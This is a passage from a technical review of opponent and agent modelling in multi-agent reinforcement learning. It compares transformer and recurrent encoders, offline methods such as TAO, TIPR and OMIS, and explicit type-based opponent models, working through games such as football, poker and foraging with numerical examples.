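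A second split of the opponents gave a similar ranking. Against unseen opponents, TAO scored 0.65 in football and 39.2 in the landmark game, while LIAM scored 0.47 and 17.1. Against seen opponents in the landmark game, both methods scored 33.5.

These results do not show that transformers beat recurrent networks. To make the comparison fair, Jing and colleagues rebuilt LIAM, MeLIBA and DRON with the same GPT-2-style blocks as TAO, and Prompt-DT was already a transformer. All the methods also learned their responses from recordings, whereas the original LIAM learned by playing.

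TAO uses the opponent's own record, while LIAM and Prompt-DT rely on the controlled agent's. The version of TAO without the first stage helps to separate the effect of this information from that of training, because it uses the same record but is trained without the representation losses. It beats LIAM against unseen opponents in both games but does much worse than LIAM against seen opponents in the landmark game. Access to the opponent's record therefore seems to explain part of TAO's advantage against unseen opponents, and the first stage seems to explain much of the rest.

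### How unfamiliar and how fast

The unseen opponents partly resembled those used in training. The four scripted football opponents combine two ways of playing without the ball (chase it or guard the goal) with two ways of playing with it (attack or evade). In the split that Jing and colleagues used to measure the speed of adaptation, both chasers were in training and both guards were held out, so each unseen script behaved like a seen one when it had the ball. The third unseen opponent was a PPO policy trained by self-play for 100,000 episodes, and the training set included one trained for 50,000.

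In the landmark game, the held-out opponents also resemble those used in training. One heads for a landmark or for the point halfway between the two landmarks, and training included one opponent with each habit. Another chases the two controlled agents alternately, and training included an opponent that chases a single agent. The test shows that TAO can cope with new combinations and variants of familiar behaviour, but it provides little evidence about the harder problem of responding to an entirely new strategy.

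Jing and colleagues measured speed by counting the episodes each method needed to reach a target return. For seen opponents, the target was the average return in the recordings, and for unseen ones it was the average return across all the methods. Against unseen opponents, TAO needed 3.8 episodes in football and 3.7 in the landmark game, compared with 7.7 and 10.4 for LIAM and 17.7 and 16.7 for Prompt-DT.

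In football, the number of episodes an agent takes to reach the target return after a switch may partly reflect how strong it is, as well as how quickly it adapts. If the agent only has to reach the target in a single episode, one win is enough, because a win earns the maximum return of 1. An agent that wins half its games would then take two episodes on average without adapting. A clearer measure would be the average return in each of the first three episodes after a switch, which would show whether play improves as the window fills.

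### When the opponent switches

After a switch, the window still contains trajectories from the previous opponent. With C = 5, the first episode against the new opponent relies on five old trajectories, the second relies on four old and one new, and all five are new from the sixth episode onward.

Suppose partner B replaces partner A in the left-or-right game, and the window contains 20 actions from each stored episode. On average, an action by either partner is about equally strong evidence of who is playing. If the agent treats the whole window as the work of one partner, the evidence typically favours A until three of the five episodes come from B, so the agent responds wrongly for three episodes. With C = 20, it needs ten episodes from B, so it responds wrongly in ten of the 50 episodes before the next switch. With C = 1, it responds wrongly only once, but it always has to judge its partner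 from just 20 actions.

Jing and colleagues tried windows of 1, 5, 10 and 20 episodes. When the test included unseen opponents, the average return fell steadily as the window grew beyond five episodes. They suggest that trajectories from the previous opponent make the current opponent harder to recognise.

TAO's training probably makes this worse. All five fragments in a training example come from the same opponent, so the training data contains no mixed windows and gives the network no reason to weight newer fragments more heavily. Training on windows that contain a switch between opponents might teach it to do so. Jing and colleagues also cite earlier work that combines posterior sampling with a test that detects when the opponent has changed. With such a test, the program could clear the window instead of waiting for old trajectories to drop out.

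Jing and colleagues tested OMIS with faster switching, using opponents that changed every 2, 5, 10 or 20 episodes, or at random intervals drawn from those values. Half of the possible opponents were unseen. Average returns generally rose only slightly as the switches became rarer, even though OMIS takes its longer-term information from the last three episodes. With a switch every two episodes, at least two of those three always date from before the latest switch. Frequent switching probably did little harm because OMIS also receives the opponent's actions from the current episode, so it can begin to correct a wrong estimate of the opponent after a few moves. TAO has no record of those actions until the episode ends.

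Neither method is designed for an opponent that changes policy during an episode. Jing and colleagues exclude this case from TAO's task definition and name it as a limitation.

### When the recorded responses are poor

TAO learns to copy the responses in its data, so it can recognise an opponent perfectly and still play badly. Suppose that in the recorded games against A, the agent went right only half the time. A network that identifies A with certainty and imitates these games will earn 0.5 points a step, although always going right would earn 0.8. The returns-to-go in TAO's input can help a little, since setting a high return steers the network towards the more successful episodes. But those episodes succeeded partly by luck, and the network cannot copy a good response that is missing from the data.

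The recordings for TAO were mostly near-optimal because the researchers could first train a strong policy against each opponent. Someone with only old game records cannot do this. *Offline Opponent Modeling with Truncated Q-driven Instant Policy Refinement* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with TIPR, a method that adds two steps to an existing opponent-modelling algorithm such as TAO.

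The first step trains a network to estimate how much reward will follow each possible action over the next H steps, given information about the opponent, D. Leaving out discounting, this estimate is

Q_H(o, a, D) = E[rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₜ₊H₋₁ | o, a, D]

In the second step, which happens during play, the program checks at each decision whether the estimates are reliable enough. If they are, it takes the action with the highest estimate, and otherwise it keeps the original policy's action. In the example with A, the estimates would be about 0.8 for right and 0.2 for left, even though the recorded agent chose each half the time, so the program could go right when the original policy, copying that agent, would have gone left.

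A long horizon H makes estimates harder to learn, because errors accumulate and more of the reward depends on later events, but a short one may leave out the reward altogether. In football, an estimate that covers five steps can't distinguish good play from bad unless a goal is near.

Jing and colleagues express this as a lower bound on the probability that the action with the highest estimate is really the best one:

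P(correct choice) ≥ f(H) g(H)

The factor f reflects how well the network can fit the estimates, and it falls as H grows. The factor g reflects how often the best action over H steps is also the best for the whole episode, and it rises with H. With made-up values for f and g of 0.9 and 0.5 for a very short horizon, 0.8 and 0.9 for a medium one, and 0.5 and 1 for the full episode, the bounds are 0.45, 0.72 and 0.5. The theory guarantees that some H gives the highest bound, but this could be the full episode, so only experiments can show whether a shorter horizon is better.

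The shorter horizon worked better in the experiments. In four competitive environments, all the existing methods performed much worse when they learned from weak data, and TIPR improved every one of them at every level of data quality. Estimates over the full episode often failed badly, and results worsened when H was too large. TIPR also did better than standard conservative methods, which handle unreliable estimates by staying close to the recorded behaviour. Jing and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the recordings and play against unseen opponents.

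The best H varied between environments. The obvious way to choose it is to try several values in actual play, which is hard for someone with only recorded games. TIPR also doesn't entirely remove the dependence on data. If the recordings never include a useful action against a certain kind of opponent, the estimate for that action is a guess.

### Games with hidden information

TAO needs the opponent's observations after each episode. In poker, these would include the cards of a player who folded, which normally stay hidden. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this requirement. Its transformer uses only its own player's history, which consists of the information available at each decision (such as the player's cards and the bets so far), the action taken and the reward.

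The aim of adapting is to earn more than a Nash equilibrium strategy would. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option with equal probability. This is safe, but it earns an average of 0 even against someone who always plays rock. Always playing paper against that opponent would earn 1.

Li and colleagues create two kinds of training opponent. Some have random action probabilities in every situation. The others are strategies saved after each round of counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm that approaches an equilibrium by repeatedly improving its strategy. These opponents range from nearly random in the early rounds to very strong in the later ones.

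They then run PPO against every opponent and record the whole learning process. As in Algorithm Distillation, the transformer learns to predict the next action in these records so it can keep improving during play. Its training starts with weak opponents, moves on to stronger ones and regularly returns to earlier ones so that it does not forget them. Without this ordering, the transformer still adapted to new opponents but earned less reward.

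The tests used two- and three-player versions of Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and the bidding game Goofspiel. The context length was 1,000, enough for well over a hundred games of Kuhn poker, in which a player makes only one or two decisions. In the two-player games, the transformer earned more than the equilibrium strategy against both training opponents and new ones. It also did better than a PPO agent trained from scratch on the same limited number of games, although PPO sometimes caught up in the simpler cases.

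Li and colleagues also compared the transformer with retraining. In two-player Leduc poker, they trained a PPO agent on the same set of opponents and then let it update its weights during play against each test opponent. The transformer did better against both familiar and new opponents. Against new opponents, the pre-trained PPO agent did worse than one starting from scratch, which suggests that what an agent learned from earlier opponents can slow retraining.

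The new opponents in these tests were all randomly generated, so they were usually weak and easy to exploit. Against equilibrium opponents, which are much harder, the transformer earned about as much in the two-player games as the equilibrium strategy and the best response did. But equilibrium opponents can't be exploited in these games, so matching those results may require little adaptation.

In the three-player games, the transformer faced two equilibrium opponents at once. It matched or beat the equilibrium strategy in Kuhn poker but earned less in Leduc poker and Goofspiel. A longer context helped in three-player Goofspiel but made little difference in two-player Kuhn poker, where a short history contains enough games to reveal the opponent's habits. Unlike in the tests of TAO and OMIS, no opponent switched strategies during these experiments.

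## Transformer and recurrent encoders compared

Like a transformer, a recurrent network can adapt to an opponent without changing its weights, because its memory changes at every step. LIAM uses this to model other agents within a single episode. The main difference is that a recurrent encoder keeps a summary of the history, while a transformer keeps a record of every step in its window.

### A summary or a record

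At each step, a GRU uses the newest input and the old memory to compute a candidate memory h̃ₜ, then mixes the candidate with the old memory:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) hₜ₋₁ + zₜ h̃ₜ

The gate zₜ has a value between 0 and 1 for each entry of the memory. Suppose one entry records that the other forager failed to help early in the episode, and its gate stays at 0.01 afterwards. About 61% of the original value remains after 50 steps (0.99⁵⁰), but only about 5% after 300. Keeping half of it for 300 steps would require a gate value of about 0.002. The network has to learn to keep the gate that low, and the training signal for learning this shrinks at a similar rate as it passes back through the same steps.

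A transformer avoids this fading as long as the step is still in its window. Attention can also select earlier steps based on later events, such as a football opponent getting the ball, whereas a recurrent network can use those steps only if it stored the relevant details at the time.

A transformer encoder needs more storage and computation than a recurrent one. The table compares an LSTM of LIAM's size, assuming 30 input numbers per step, with a transformer of TransAM's size that keeps a full 400-step Overcooked episode and reuses its earlier keys and values.

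| | LSTM, 128 units | Transformer, four blocks of width 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers stored at step 400 | 256 | 1.2 million |
| Multiplications at step 1 | 0.1 million | 2.4 million |
| Multiplications at step 400 | 0.1 million | 6 million |

A transformer can train faster than an LSTM even when it does more arithmetic, because it can process all the steps of a recorded trajectory at once, whereas an LSTM has to go through them in order. *RLBenchNet* (Smirnov and Gu, 2025) compared several networks of roughly equal size under the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO. Its speed figures imply that Transformer-XL, a transformer that carries information over from earlier segments of the history, trained about three times as fast as the LSTM.

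### When each should do better

In the left-or-right game, a summary is all the agent needs. The logarithm of the odds in favour of partner A follows a simple recurrence:

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + log [p_A(aₜ) / p_B(aₜ)]

Each left adds 0.69 to a running total and each right subtracts 1.10. A recurrent network can keep this total in one entry of its memory, whereas a transformer has to reconstruct it from an average and a count.

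Multiplying the old total by 0.95 at each step makes the recurrence suitable for partners who switch policy. The total then levels off at about 6.7 against A, or odds of about 800 to 1, and after a switch to B it typically takes about 12 steps to return to even odds. Without the decay, 200 steps against A would bring the total to about 67, and cancelling it would take about 175 steps against B. A transformer that added up the evidence in a 20-action window would need about nine steps.

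*Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical justification for this kind of memory, based on its ability to track a hidden state. It also describes transformers' impact in reinforcement learning as "more modest" than in supervised learning, and attributes this to their lack of recurrence and the quadratic complexity of attention.

A transformer should have the advantage when the evidence consists of a few revealing moments long before the decision. The agent may need to remember only one fact, but a recurrent network has difficulty learning to retain it through hundreds of irrelevant steps. However, a recurrent network may still retain an event that a transformer's window no longer covers. Long episodes therefore favour the transformer only if a long window is practical.

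With little data, the recurrent network would probably learn faster than the transformer. It processes events in order and takes in the newest one last, so order and recency are part of its structure. A transformer has to learn from examples how much weight to give each position, and this flexibility brings little benefit if most of the useful evidence is only a few steps old.

Unstable training is another reason to prefer recurrence. *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that standard transformers were too unstable in reinforcement learning and often failed to learn at all. It introduces the gated transformer GTrXL, which replaces the simple addition in each residual connection with a learned gate. The best version, which used a gate like the GRU's, was about as robust as an LSTM to random seeds and training settings and scored higher on the DMLab-30, Numpad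 and Memory Maze benchmarks.

This instability may be less of a problem in agent modelling. The networks in those experiments had to learn from reward what to remember, whereas encoders like LIAM's and TransAM's also have a prediction loss. *StratFormer* (2026) describes a poker transformer that uses even more supervision. Its encoder starts from a network trained to imitate an equilibrium strategy, and further training uses target actions for both the agent's own decisions and its predictions of the opponent. It can process up to 3,000 tokens, or about 375 hands, and transformers should be most useful on histories this long.

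### LIAM and its baselines

LIAM's encoder consists of one LSTM layer and one linear layer, each with 128 units. At every step, it receives the controlled agent's current observation and previous action. The LSTM's state resets at the start of each episode. The policy has no memory of its own, so it gets information about earlier steps only through the encoder.

Papoudakis and colleagues created ten fixed policies for each of three environments: level-based foraging, predator-prey, and the game of hidden colours (double speaker-listener). In foraging, four of the ten policies follow hand-written rules, such as going to the nearest food, and six were trained with reinforcement learning. Each predator team is a random combination of hand-written and trained policies.

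In all three environments, LIAM's returns were closer to those of the upper baseline, FIAM, than to those of the lower baseline, NAM. FIAM's encoder receives the modelled agents' actual trajectory. NAM also has a recurrent network, so memory alone does not explain LIAM's advantage over it. LIAM also beat VariBad, whose recurrent encoder learns to predict the controlled agent's own next observation and reward. LIAM's encoder seems to have benefited specifically from learning to predict the other agents.

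In the speaker-listener game, LIAM identified both the agent's hidden colour and the other agent's action with over 90% accuracy after 10 steps. Action accuracy at step 20 was lower in foraging and predator-prey, where the other agents are sometimes out of sight and LIAM has to rely on remembered observations of them.

Removing either the observations or the actions from the encoder's input significantly lowered returns in the speaker-listener game. The agent's messages are part of its actions, and its observations show how the other agent responds. Without the actions, the encoder receives the responses but not the messages that prompted them.

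Papoudakis and colleagues also tested LIAM in this game with 100 policies, made by pairing every way of encoding the colours with every way of moving. LIAM's lead over a recurrent network that classifies the other agent's policy grew considerably. This suggests that a recurrent encoder can handle many policies when they share components, although it was trained on all 100.

LIAM has the stated limit that the modelled agent's actions must affect what the controlled agent observes. TransAM has the same limit, because a longer memory cannot recover information the controlled agent never received.

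Episodes in foraging and predator-prey last at most 50 steps, which an LSTM can usually handle. LIAM's results therefore show that recurrence is good enough for short interactions, but provide little evidence about long ones.

### TransAM's main experiment

Wallace and colleagues trained TransAM and several baselines for 10 million steps in predator-prey, cooperative navigation, Overcooked and level-based foraging, with five random seeds for each. TransAM had the highest returns, with LIAM close behind. Two other baselines help explain the results: CAIL, which combines a recurrent encoder with conditional imitation, and PEL, the adaptation of TAO's losses described earlier.

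| Method | Encoder | Training signal | Returns | Predicting the others' actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransAM | Transformer | Reconstruction | Highest | Best in the two cooperative games, weaker in foraging |
| LIAM | Recurrent | Reconstruction | Close to TransAM | Behind the other methods |
| CAIL | Recurrent | Imitation | High in the cooperative games, low in the other two | Comparable to TransAM outside the cooperative games |
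| PEL | Transformer | Imitation and contrastive | Lowest in most games | Good |
| CARL | Recurrent | Contrastive | Moderate | Not applicable |

The training signal seems to have affected returns more than the type of encoder did. The two methods that reconstruct observations and actions did best, though one uses a transformer and the other an LSTM. PEL also uses a transformer but came last in most games.

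Better action prediction did not lead to higher returns either. LIAM predicted actions less accurately than PEL and CAIL but had much higher returns. Wallace and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between modelling the other agents and maximising reward. But the accuracy figures cover only actions, and LIAM also learns to predict what the other agents observe. Its representation may therefore contain useful information about the situation that these figures don't measure.

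Wallace and colleagues write that TransAM's predictions were more accurate than those of all the baselines in both cooperative games, but also that PEL, the other transformer, matched or surpassed TransAM's accuracy in three of the four games. These statements can't both be true, so it is unclear how much better TransAM's predictions were than PEL's.

Wallace and colleagues also report that TransAM's predictions improved during an episode as its cumulative reward grew. This is weak evidence that better predictions led to more reward, because cumulative reward grows anyway when most rewards are positive. The comparison between games is a little more informative. TransAM learned to predict its partner fastest in Overcooked, where it also had its largest lead in returns, and it struggled with both in foraging. But with only four games, many other differences between them could explain this pattern.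 Overcooked episodes are also long, which may favour a transformer, but the layout was cramped room, where even agents that have never played together cooperate well.

### Whether the comparison isolates the encoder

TransAM's experimental set-up includes an LSTM layer, but it is unclear which methods use it. Wallace and colleagues write that they used the actor-critic algorithm A2C with one LSTM layer and one linear layer, both of width 128, and then describe the transformer as an addition. The sentence may describe only the recurrent baselines, since LIAM's encoder has exactly these two layers, or it may describe a policy network shared by all the methods. The formula for TransAM's policy, π(aₜ | oₜ, Eₜ), contains no separate memory, which makes the first reading slightly more likely.

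If only the baselines use an LSTM, the experiment compares a transformer with a recurrent encoder, as intended. If every policy uses one, TransAM has both kinds of memory, and its results would show the effect of adding a transformer to a recurrent policy rather than replacing recurrence with a transformer.

The two encoders also seem to differ greatly in size. Wallace and colleagues give no parameter counts. TransAM's four blocks should contain about 790,000 weights, while an encoder built like LIAM's should contain about 100,000. TransAM's small lead could therefore come from its greater size or depth rather than from attention. An LSTM with about 385 units would have roughly as many weights as the transformer.

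TransAM's encoder also receives the previous reward, which the original LIAM does not use. In predator-prey, the prey can tell from this reward whether one predator caught it or several did. An LSTM could use this information just as well. For a fair test, researchers would give both encoders the same inputs, losses, policy network and number of weights, then vary how long ago the revealing event happened.

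TransAM sometimes earned more reward than the Oracle, even though Wallace and colleagues call the Oracle an upper bound. The Oracle's extra information describes only the present moment, and it has no encoder to summarise the history. If the other forager is standing next to food and has already failed to help twice, the Oracle receives the forager's current observation and action, while TransAM's input contains evidence of the two earlier failures. FIAM is a better reference because it encodes the whole trajectory so far.

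The explanation is less convincing if the Oracle's policy also contains the LSTM, since the policy could then retain information about the earlier failures. In that case, the Oracle may have done worse because its larger input was harder to learn from, or because it lacked the extra training signal that TransAM's encoder received.

### Separating memory from credit assignment

Studies of single agents provide better-controlled comparisons. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) aimed to separate memory from credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a later reward. They compared LSTMs and transformers of the same width, 128, and chose the number of layers separately for each. The transformer's context window always covered the whole episode.

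In the first test, the agent sees at the start which of two goals is correct, then walks down a long corridor and chooses between them at the end. Any wrong move in the corridor brings an immediate penalty, so the only difficulty is remembering the goal. The transformer solved the task even when it had to remember the goal for 1,500 steps. The LSTM began to fail at 250 steps, where it did worse than a memoryless agent that guesses.

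A small change to the task removed the transformer's advantage in long episodes. In this second version, the agent has to take one step away from the corridor to find out which goal is correct, and it is rewarded for using that information only at the end of the episode. Both networks failed at a length of 250 steps. The transformer did better than the LSTM at around 100 steps, so it helped somewhat with credit assignment, but not over long delays.

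Agents that model others can face both problems. Remembering an opponent's revealing move is like the first version, and the transformer's advantage should carry over if the move is still in the window. Testing an opponent to discover its policy is like the second. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent learns whether it faces Coop or Grim only by defecting, and remembering the result better doesn't help it learn when the test is worthwhile. A transformer encoder may therefore help an agent draw better inferences from the evidence it happens to get without making it better at seeking evidence.

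Ni and colleagues define a task's memory length as the number of recent steps that matter for predicting the next observation and reward. The left-or-right game has a memory length equal to the whole episode, because every past action changes the odds slightly, but an agent can play it by keeping a single running total. They acknowledge that their measure does not capture how much information the agent has to store. A long memory length is therefore not in itself a reason to use a transformer.

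In a harder version with images, the agent sees a colour, collects apples for a while and then has to choose the door of that colour. With long delays, the transformer chose the right door only slightly more often than the LSTM, and both were close to the one-in-three success rate of guessing. The transformer did collect many more apples. Reward from the apples probably made it harder to learn from the reward for remembering the colour. Something similar could happen when an encoder learns about a partner from reward alone and most of that reward doesn't depend on who the partner is. This is another reason to use a separate prediction loss.

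The transformer needed more experience than the LSTM in most of the tasks where only recent events mattered. In these tasks, Ni and colleagues hid either the positions or the velocities of simulated robots, which a network can estimate from the last few observations. They note that POPGym, a benchmark of partially observable tasks, gave a similar result for GRUs. Many agent-modelling tasks probably resemble these more than the long corridor task. For example, Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchen partners show their speed repeatedly, and a plain GRU learned to represent it.

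But LSTMs can be unstable too. In the image task, about 30% of Ni and colleagues' LSTM runs with a delay of 1,000 steps broke down because of invalid gradients.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Smirnov and Gu included the state-space models Mamba and Mamba-2. These models update a fixed-size memory, as a recurrent network does, but the update is linear in the old memory, so they can process a training sequence in parallel. They combine the small memory of an LSTM with much of the transformer's training speed.

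| Task | Did well | Did worse |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole without velocities | GRU, LSTM, Mamba-2, last four observations | Transformer-XL |
| LunarLander without velocities | Transformer-XL, GTrXL, last four observations | GRU, LSTM, Mamba, Mamba-2 |
| MiniGrid Memory-S11 | Mamba-2, Transformer-XL, GTrXL | GRU, LSTM, Mamba |

"Last four observations" is a simple network without memory that receives the four most recent observations together. It did well in LunarLander, so the transformers' success there doesn't show that they benefited from a long memory. The clearest evidence that a longer memory helps comes from Memory-S11, where GRU and LSTM learned nothing useful. Mamba-2 did best there, with a reward of about 0.96, so an encoder doesn't need attention to solve this kind of task. Mamba models also used about an eighth as much memory as Transformer-XL.

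The failures are harder to interpret than the successes, because Smirnov and Gu did not tune each network extensively. They used a single recurrent layer and, in MiniGrid, the recommended settings for the transformers. Their version of Mamba could also carry information from one episode to the next, which may explain some of its poor results. This would be a particular problem for modelling other agents if the partner changed between episodes, as it does when training LIAM and TransAM.

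Gating made little difference in most of these tasks, although it made learning more stable in Memory-S11. The much larger benefit in the original GTrXL experiments may depend on harder tasks or larger networks. TransAM's small encoder trained successfully without gates, so it may not need them.

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) compares a GRU, a transformer and a state-space model with equally large memories. The method combines two learned representations, one of the agent's situation and one of the outcomes it could reach. The transformer and the state-space model worked reasonably well when used for only one of these representations, but training collapsed when neither representation used a GRU. The result comes from one simulated walking robot with unreliable observations, but it suggests that in agent modelling, where an encoder and a policy often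 learn together, a memory that works with one training arrangement may fail with another.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (Daniel, de Kock and colleagues, 2025) replaces the attention layers in Wen and colleagues' Multi-Agent Transformer with layers of Mamba, a state-space model. Across 21 cooperative tasks, the new version matched the transformer's returns and learned faster. Its time per decision grew in proportion to the number of agents, whereas the transformer's grew with the square of that number. This could help an encoder that gives each modelled agent its own tokens. But neither model's sequence contains past behaviour, so the results don't show whether Mamba can infer a partner's policy.

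*Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (Wang, He and Jin, 2026) questions whether a recurrent network's memory needs training. Wang, He and Jin gave a GRU and a linear recurrent unit (a simple state-space model) random weights, froze them, and trained only the layers around them. The frozen memories could recall information over hundreds of steps and did about as well as trained ones in most tasks, but modestly worse in a few. With PPO, freezing the GRU cut the number of trainable weights from about 1.39 million to 0.6 million.

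A frozen memory would take little compute as a baseline for agent modelling. If it matched LIAM or TransAM when trained with the same prediction loss, their more elaborate encoders would be hard to justify. Wang, He and Jin cite an earlier study in which frozen recurrent networks failed at counting tasks, which gives some reason to expect a frozen memory to fall short. Identifying a partner often involves something close to counting, such as keeping the running total in the left-or-right game. A frozen linear memory with a suitable decay could still track recent evidence, which may be enough when the partner's habits show up often.

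## Comparison with explicit opponent models

A recurrent or transformer encoder produces a vector whose individual numbers have no agreed meaning. An explicit opponent model gives the decision procedure a statement about the other agent, such as "goes left with probability 0.8" or "is heading for the northern landmark". Albrecht and Stone divide the main methods into seven families, five of which matter most here.

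| Family | What the model predicts | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reconstruction | Action probabilities, fitted to observed actions | May need many observations |
| Type-based reasoning | Action probabilities, taken from a list of known behaviours | Predicts badly if the list lacks the right behaviour |
| Classification | A label such as "aggressive", or a number | Needs data in advance and is hard to update during play |
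| Plan recognition | A goal and the steps towards it | Often needs a library of possible plans |
| Recursive reasoning | The next action, by simulating the other agent's reasoning | Takes much computation and assumes rationality |

The other two families are graphical models, which represent an agent's causal beliefs and preferences as a graph, and group modelling, which predicts the joint behaviour of a team.

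### Counting actions or choosing from a list

The oldest form of policy reconstruction is fictitious play, from 1951, in which an agent counts how often the other player has taken each action and treats the frequencies as probabilities. In the left-or-right game, an agent whose list of candidates contains only partners A and B mistakes the third partner, C, for B and goes to the wrong side. An agent that counts will eventually estimate C's probability of going left at 0.55 and go right, but this can take many observations. After 20 actions, there is a 25% chance that C has gone right more often than left, and after 100 actions the chance is still 13%.

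Learning an agent's action probabilities by counting is much slower when its behaviour depends on the situation. Albrecht and Stone note that if an action depends on the last n observations, and each observation can take m values, there are up to mⁿ separate sets of probabilities to learn. Three observations with ten possible values each give 1,000 sets, and each set needs its own data.

Type-based reasoning avoids this by starting with complete policies. Each type gives action probabilities for every situation, even those that have not come up yet, so the agent may need only a few observations to choose between types by Bayes' rule. A type can be any program that turns a history into action probabilities. A designer can write it by hand or learn it from earlier opponents, and it can also learn during play, for example by counting actions. A type can also have parameters, such as the probability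 of going left, which the agent estimates along with the type.

The list of possible opponent types need not contain the exact opponent. Albrecht and Stone describe experiments in a grid-world pursuit game, where a planner drew a type for each other agent at the start of every simulated game. The planner could perform well without the true types if the list included similar ones. Albrecht and Stone also describe a method from simulated robot soccer that uses statistical tests to compare a team's behaviour with known models. A later version adds a new model when none of the existing ones fit, a situation that ordinary Bayesian updating cannot detect.

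Explicit opponent types also let an agent plan how to gather information. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Coop and Grim, an agent that knows both types' policies can calculate how much reward it could lose by defecting as a test before it tries it. An encoder only summarises the evidence so far, so the policy has to use reward to learn when a test is worthwhile.

### DRON: opponent features inside a value network

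*Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He et al., 2016) introduced DRON, which lies between an explicit model and a learned vector. It is a form of Q-learning, in which a network estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. One part of DRON processes the state, and another processes hand-chosen features of the opponent. In a football game on a 6 × 9 grid, these features include the opponent's latest move, how often it has approached or avoided the agent, and how often the agent has lost the ball to it.

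One version of DRON combines several expert networks:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and depend on the opponent features. If two experts value an action at 0.8 and 0.2, and their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the combined value is 0.65. The weights resemble a belief over types, but the network has to learn the types, and does so only to the extent that they improve its value estimates.

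DRON can optionally be trained to predict the opponent as an extra task. He et al. tried two such tasks, predicting the opponent's action and predicting whether it was in attacking or defensive mode. The table shows average rewards after training had stabilised.

| Network | No extra task | Predicts action | Predicts mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-network | 0.616 | – | – |
| DRON, features joined to the state | 0.660 | 0.672 | 0.669 |
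| DRON, several experts | 0.675 | 0.664 | 0.672 |

Most of the gain came from the opponent features, and the explicit predictions added little. The ordinary network received only the current positions and who had the ball, so it scored lower mainly because it had no record of the opponent's behaviour. The opponent also had only two modes, both included in training, which made the test easier. Hand-chosen features can distinguish only opponents that differ in those features, which may help explain DRON's poor results against unseen opponents in the landmark game.

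### Inferring goals and nested beliefs

An agent can also predict another agent's behaviour by working out what it would do in the other's place. Jing and colleagues describe a method by Raileanu and colleagues (2018) in which the agent uses its own policy to learn the other agent's goal from the other agent's observations and actions. Suppose another forager could be heading for the eastern or the northern food, with both equally likely at first, and it steps east. If the controlled agent would step east 90% of the time when heading for the eastern food and 10% when heading for the northern food, the odds are now 9 to 1 that the other forager is heading for the eastern food.

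This method does not need a list of other agents' policies, but it assumes that the other agent would pursue a goal the same way the controlled agent would. That assumption is risky with people, since Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents coordinated badly with a stand-in for a human. Many plan recognition methods similarly assume that the observed agent takes an efficient route to its goal.

Recursive reasoning applies when the other agent may be modelling the controlled agent. Suppose a level-0 player in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. A level-1 player expects this and plays paper, a level-2 player expects paper and plays scissors, and a level-3 player expects scissors and plays rock. MBOM, a method by Yu and colleagues (2022), simulates opponents at different levels in a model of the environment and combines them by Bayesian mixing. If the opponent keeps playing paper, the mixture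 should give level 1 more weight. Levels 0 and 3 can't be told apart because both play rock, but this is harmless because paper is the best response to both. In longer games, computation is a bigger problem because each extra level adds another decision problem to solve.

### Stated beliefs and learned vectors

Researchers can check an explicit prediction directly when they want to know why an agent acted as it did. To examine an encoder's vector, they have to train a probe, as Mon-Williams and colleagues did, or keep the decoder that LIAM and TransAM discard after training. Either method may show that the vector contains a piece of information, but not that the policy used it. The same doubt applies to the predictions from DRON's extra tasks, because a prediction explains a decision only if the agent used it to decide.

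A belief over types also includes a measure of the agent's certainty, which a planner can use. A vector may contain the same information, but not as a number that someone can read and check. However, the number can be badly wrong, as when an agent becomes almost certain that C is B.

An encoder needs a lot of training data (10 million steps in each environment for TransAM), but during play it needs only the current history. Counting the opponent's actions needs no prior training but many observations of the current opponent. Type-based models need few observations, but someone has to write the types or learn them from earlier games.

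Most explicit methods also require observations of the other agent's actions. Of the 29 entries in Albrecht and Stone's table of policy reconstruction methods, 21 assume full observability, and the survey lists partial observability as an open problem. The strongest argument for LIAM and TransAM is that they need only the controlled agent's own trajectory during play.

Neither approach guarantees a good response to an opponent unlike any in training. A belief over types puts most weight on the most similar known type, while an encoder produces a vector that the policy may not handle well. With an explicit model, the agent can at least compare its predictions with the opponent's moves and switch to a cautious policy if the predictions keep failing.

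The advantage of explicit models is clearest in planning. To compare two actions, a planner must predict how the other agent would respond to each, including in situations that have not occurred. A vector summarising the past can't provide these predictions by itself, but a network could predict the responses from the vector and a hypothetical situation. A learned representation can therefore be an input to an explicit model.

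### How OMIS searches with its opponent model

OMIS combines the two approaches. Jing and colleagues first used PPO to train a best response to each of ten opponent policies, then recorded games between each opponent and its best response. They used these games to train a transformer with three outputs. The actor learns to propose the agent's action by copying the best responses, the imitator learns to predict the opponent's action, and the critic learns to predict the return from the current state.

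Before each real move, OMIS simulates every legal action:

1. Try the action in a simulated copy of the game, with an opponent action drawn from the imitator.
2. Calculate the reward and next state from the game's rules, and add the imagined opponent action to the context.
3. Continue for L more steps, with the actor choosing for the agent and the imitator for the opponent.
4. Add the critic's estimate for the final state.

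OMIS does this M times for each action and averages the results:

Q̂(s, a) = (1/M) Σₘ [ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴸ r_L + γᴸ⁺¹ V ]

where r₀ to r_L are the simulated rewards and V is the critic's estimate. If the size of the highest Q̂, ignoring its sign, is above a threshold, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it follows the actor.

In a foraging example with invented numbers, the agent stands beside a large food item that takes two agents to collect. It can try to collect the item now, for a reward of 0.5 if its partner joins in, or walk to a small item and collect it alone at the next step, for 0.3. Let L = 1, M = 3 and γ = 0.7, and suppose the critic's estimate is always 0.2. The critic contributes 0.7² × 0.2 = 0.098. In two of the three simulations, the imitator predicts that the partner will join in.

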